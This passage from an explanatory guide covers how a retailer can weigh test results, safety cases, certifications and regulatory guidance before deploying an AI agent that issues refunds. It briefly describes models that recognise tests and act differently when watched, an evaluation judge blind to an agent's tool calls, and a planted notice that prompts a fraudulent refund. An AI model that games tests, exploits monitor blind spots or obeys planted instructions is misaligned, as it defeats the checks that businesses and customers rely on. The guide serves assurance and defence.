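Kaur also sets out which claims a clean result can support. At a failure rate of 1%, doubling the odds of safety takes 138 clean tests, and raising them tenfold takes 458. The retailer's 417 tests, if independent, are enough to double the odds but not to raise them tenfold. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 417 tests are too few even to double them.

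### Building a safety case

The team can combine test results with evidence that has no failure rate, such as a code review, in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The retailer might use three claims to argue that the agent will not expose the customer database.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The account tool returns only the logged-in customer's record | Code inspection and direct calls to the tool | The tool trusts an order number that the agent supplies |
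| The agent has no other route to customer data | A list of its permissions | An engineer later adds a reporting tool |
| Staff would stop a leak within an hour | A rehearsed shutdown | The rehearsal took place in office hours |

A critic should start with the third column. If the team is 95% confident in each claim, it can be only about 85% confident that all three hold, unless it knows that the doubts overlap. The clean result on 417 tests supports the first claim, as a modest check that the engineers have not missed an obvious fault.

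A safety case that covers only the underlying model would not be enough, because the model might be connected to a badly written refund tool.

Combining evidence in a safety case is hard because evaluations can share flaws. Suppose a safe agent would pass each of three evaluations, and an unsafe one would have a 10% chance of passing each. If the evaluations are independent, a safe agent is 1,000 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass all three. But if there is a 10% chance that all three share a flaw that lets any agent pass, such as a judge that sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls, a safe agent is only about 10 times as likely to pass all three.

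| Evaluations passed | Evidence for safety if independent | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 9.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |

Evaluations with this possible flaw can never together favour safety by more than 10 to 1, however many the agent passes. Kaur makes a similar argument about models that recognise tests. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it thinks someone is testing it, all the results depend on that strategy, which limits how much evidence they can provide together.

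A risk team can easily count the same evidence twice. A vendor might present its AIUC-1 certificate, pass rates and insurance policy as three reasons for confidence, even though all three depend on AIUC's tests. Inspecting the account tool adds more evidence, because it could reveal a fault that those tests missed and doesn't depend on how the model behaves when someone is watching.

Kaur suggests that a risk team could in principle calculate the most confidence each source of evidence could provide, and reject any safety case whose stated confidence is higher than its sources could support together. Kaur is not sure this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. A simpler check is to ask, for each pair of sources, what single mistake would make both wrong.

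### What official guidance adds

The FSB published its final report on AI in finance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT reports that it contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from selection to daily use. They include assessing risk before and after deployment, testing and monitoring performance, human oversight, and managing dependence on outside AI providers. In its commentary on the consultation draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they are not binding.

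A retailer is outside the FSB's remit, but an agent that issues refunds raises many of the same problems as one that makes payments. The draft's advice on transaction limits and approval would work for the retailer with almost no changes.

NIST's risk management framework is not specific to finance, but it lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. For the retailer, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is mainly a reason to ask the vendor what risk assessment the model's developer has done.

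The guidance helps a team decide what to examine and who should be responsible. It doesn't set a failure rate below which any company can safely deploy an agent, and one threshold is unlikely to suit both a $200 refund and access to a customer database.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

AIUC-1's retests are quarterly, but an agent can change between them. AIUC urged the FSB to list the changes that should trigger a reassessment. AIUC's own list covers changes to the model, instructions, data, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring, hosting, scale of use and threats. AIUC generally prefers to reassess only what a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected.

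| Change to the retailer's agent | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new model version | All the tests |
| New instructions or filters | Tests in the affected categories, and a check on legitimate requests |
| Access to supplier emails | Attacks planted in emails |
| A refund limit of $2,000 | The loss estimate and the approval rules |
| A launch in another country | The exposure estimate, and tests in the local language |
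| An incident, a near miss or a new kind of attack | Tests of that attack, and direct checks of the limits |

If a change would take the agent outside its operating envelope, AIUC recommends revisiting the deployment decision before the expanded use begins. The retailer can do this only if it knows about the change, so its contract should require the vendor to announce new model versions in advance.

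Near misses are especially useful evidence. Suppose an attacker plants a notice that causes the agent to request a $5,000 refund, and the software rejects the request. The retailer loses nothing but learns that the agent can fail in real use. Counting these rejections each month gives the retailer evidence about real attacks that no certificate can provide.

### When the buyer is a small shop

A shop with ten employees has no risk team, and its owner could reasonably object that nobody there will calculate a likelihood ratio. Without a certificate, the owner would probably rely on the vendor's sales pitch. A common certificate spreads the cost of testing across all customers, and a vendor that must pass outside tests will probably fix some faults it would otherwise ignore.

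This objection is largely right about common failures, which are much the same for every shop that uses the agent. If 1,000 shops each spent $5,000 on their own tests, they would pay $5 million in total, mostly to find the same faults. The objection is weaker for rare, severe failures, and it fails if the certificate leads the owner to give the agent more power than it needs.

DIGIT reports that the FSB's guidance allows lighter measures at smaller firms and for lower-risk uses. AIUC, however, found that the main case studies in the FSB's draft were weighted towards large banks, and asked for examples from smaller institutions. AIUC also supports pooled assurance, in which several buyers could share the cost of one review.

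With an afternoon to spare, the owner should keep these steps, in this order:

1. Turn off every tool and permission the agent doesn't need, and set a low cap on anything that moves money.
2. Find out how to switch the agent off, and make sure someone can do it at weekends.
3. Check that the certificate covers the tools that remain.
4. Ask for the number of tests and failures in the one or two categories that could cost the most, from the latest quarterly retest.
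5. Repeat the check when the vendor changes the model or adds a tool.

If the answer to the fourth question is that the agent failed no tests, the owner can divide three by the number of tests to get a rough upper bound on its failure rate. The full template, the decision threshold and the written safety case can wait until the shop wants to give the agent a task where failure would be unacceptable.
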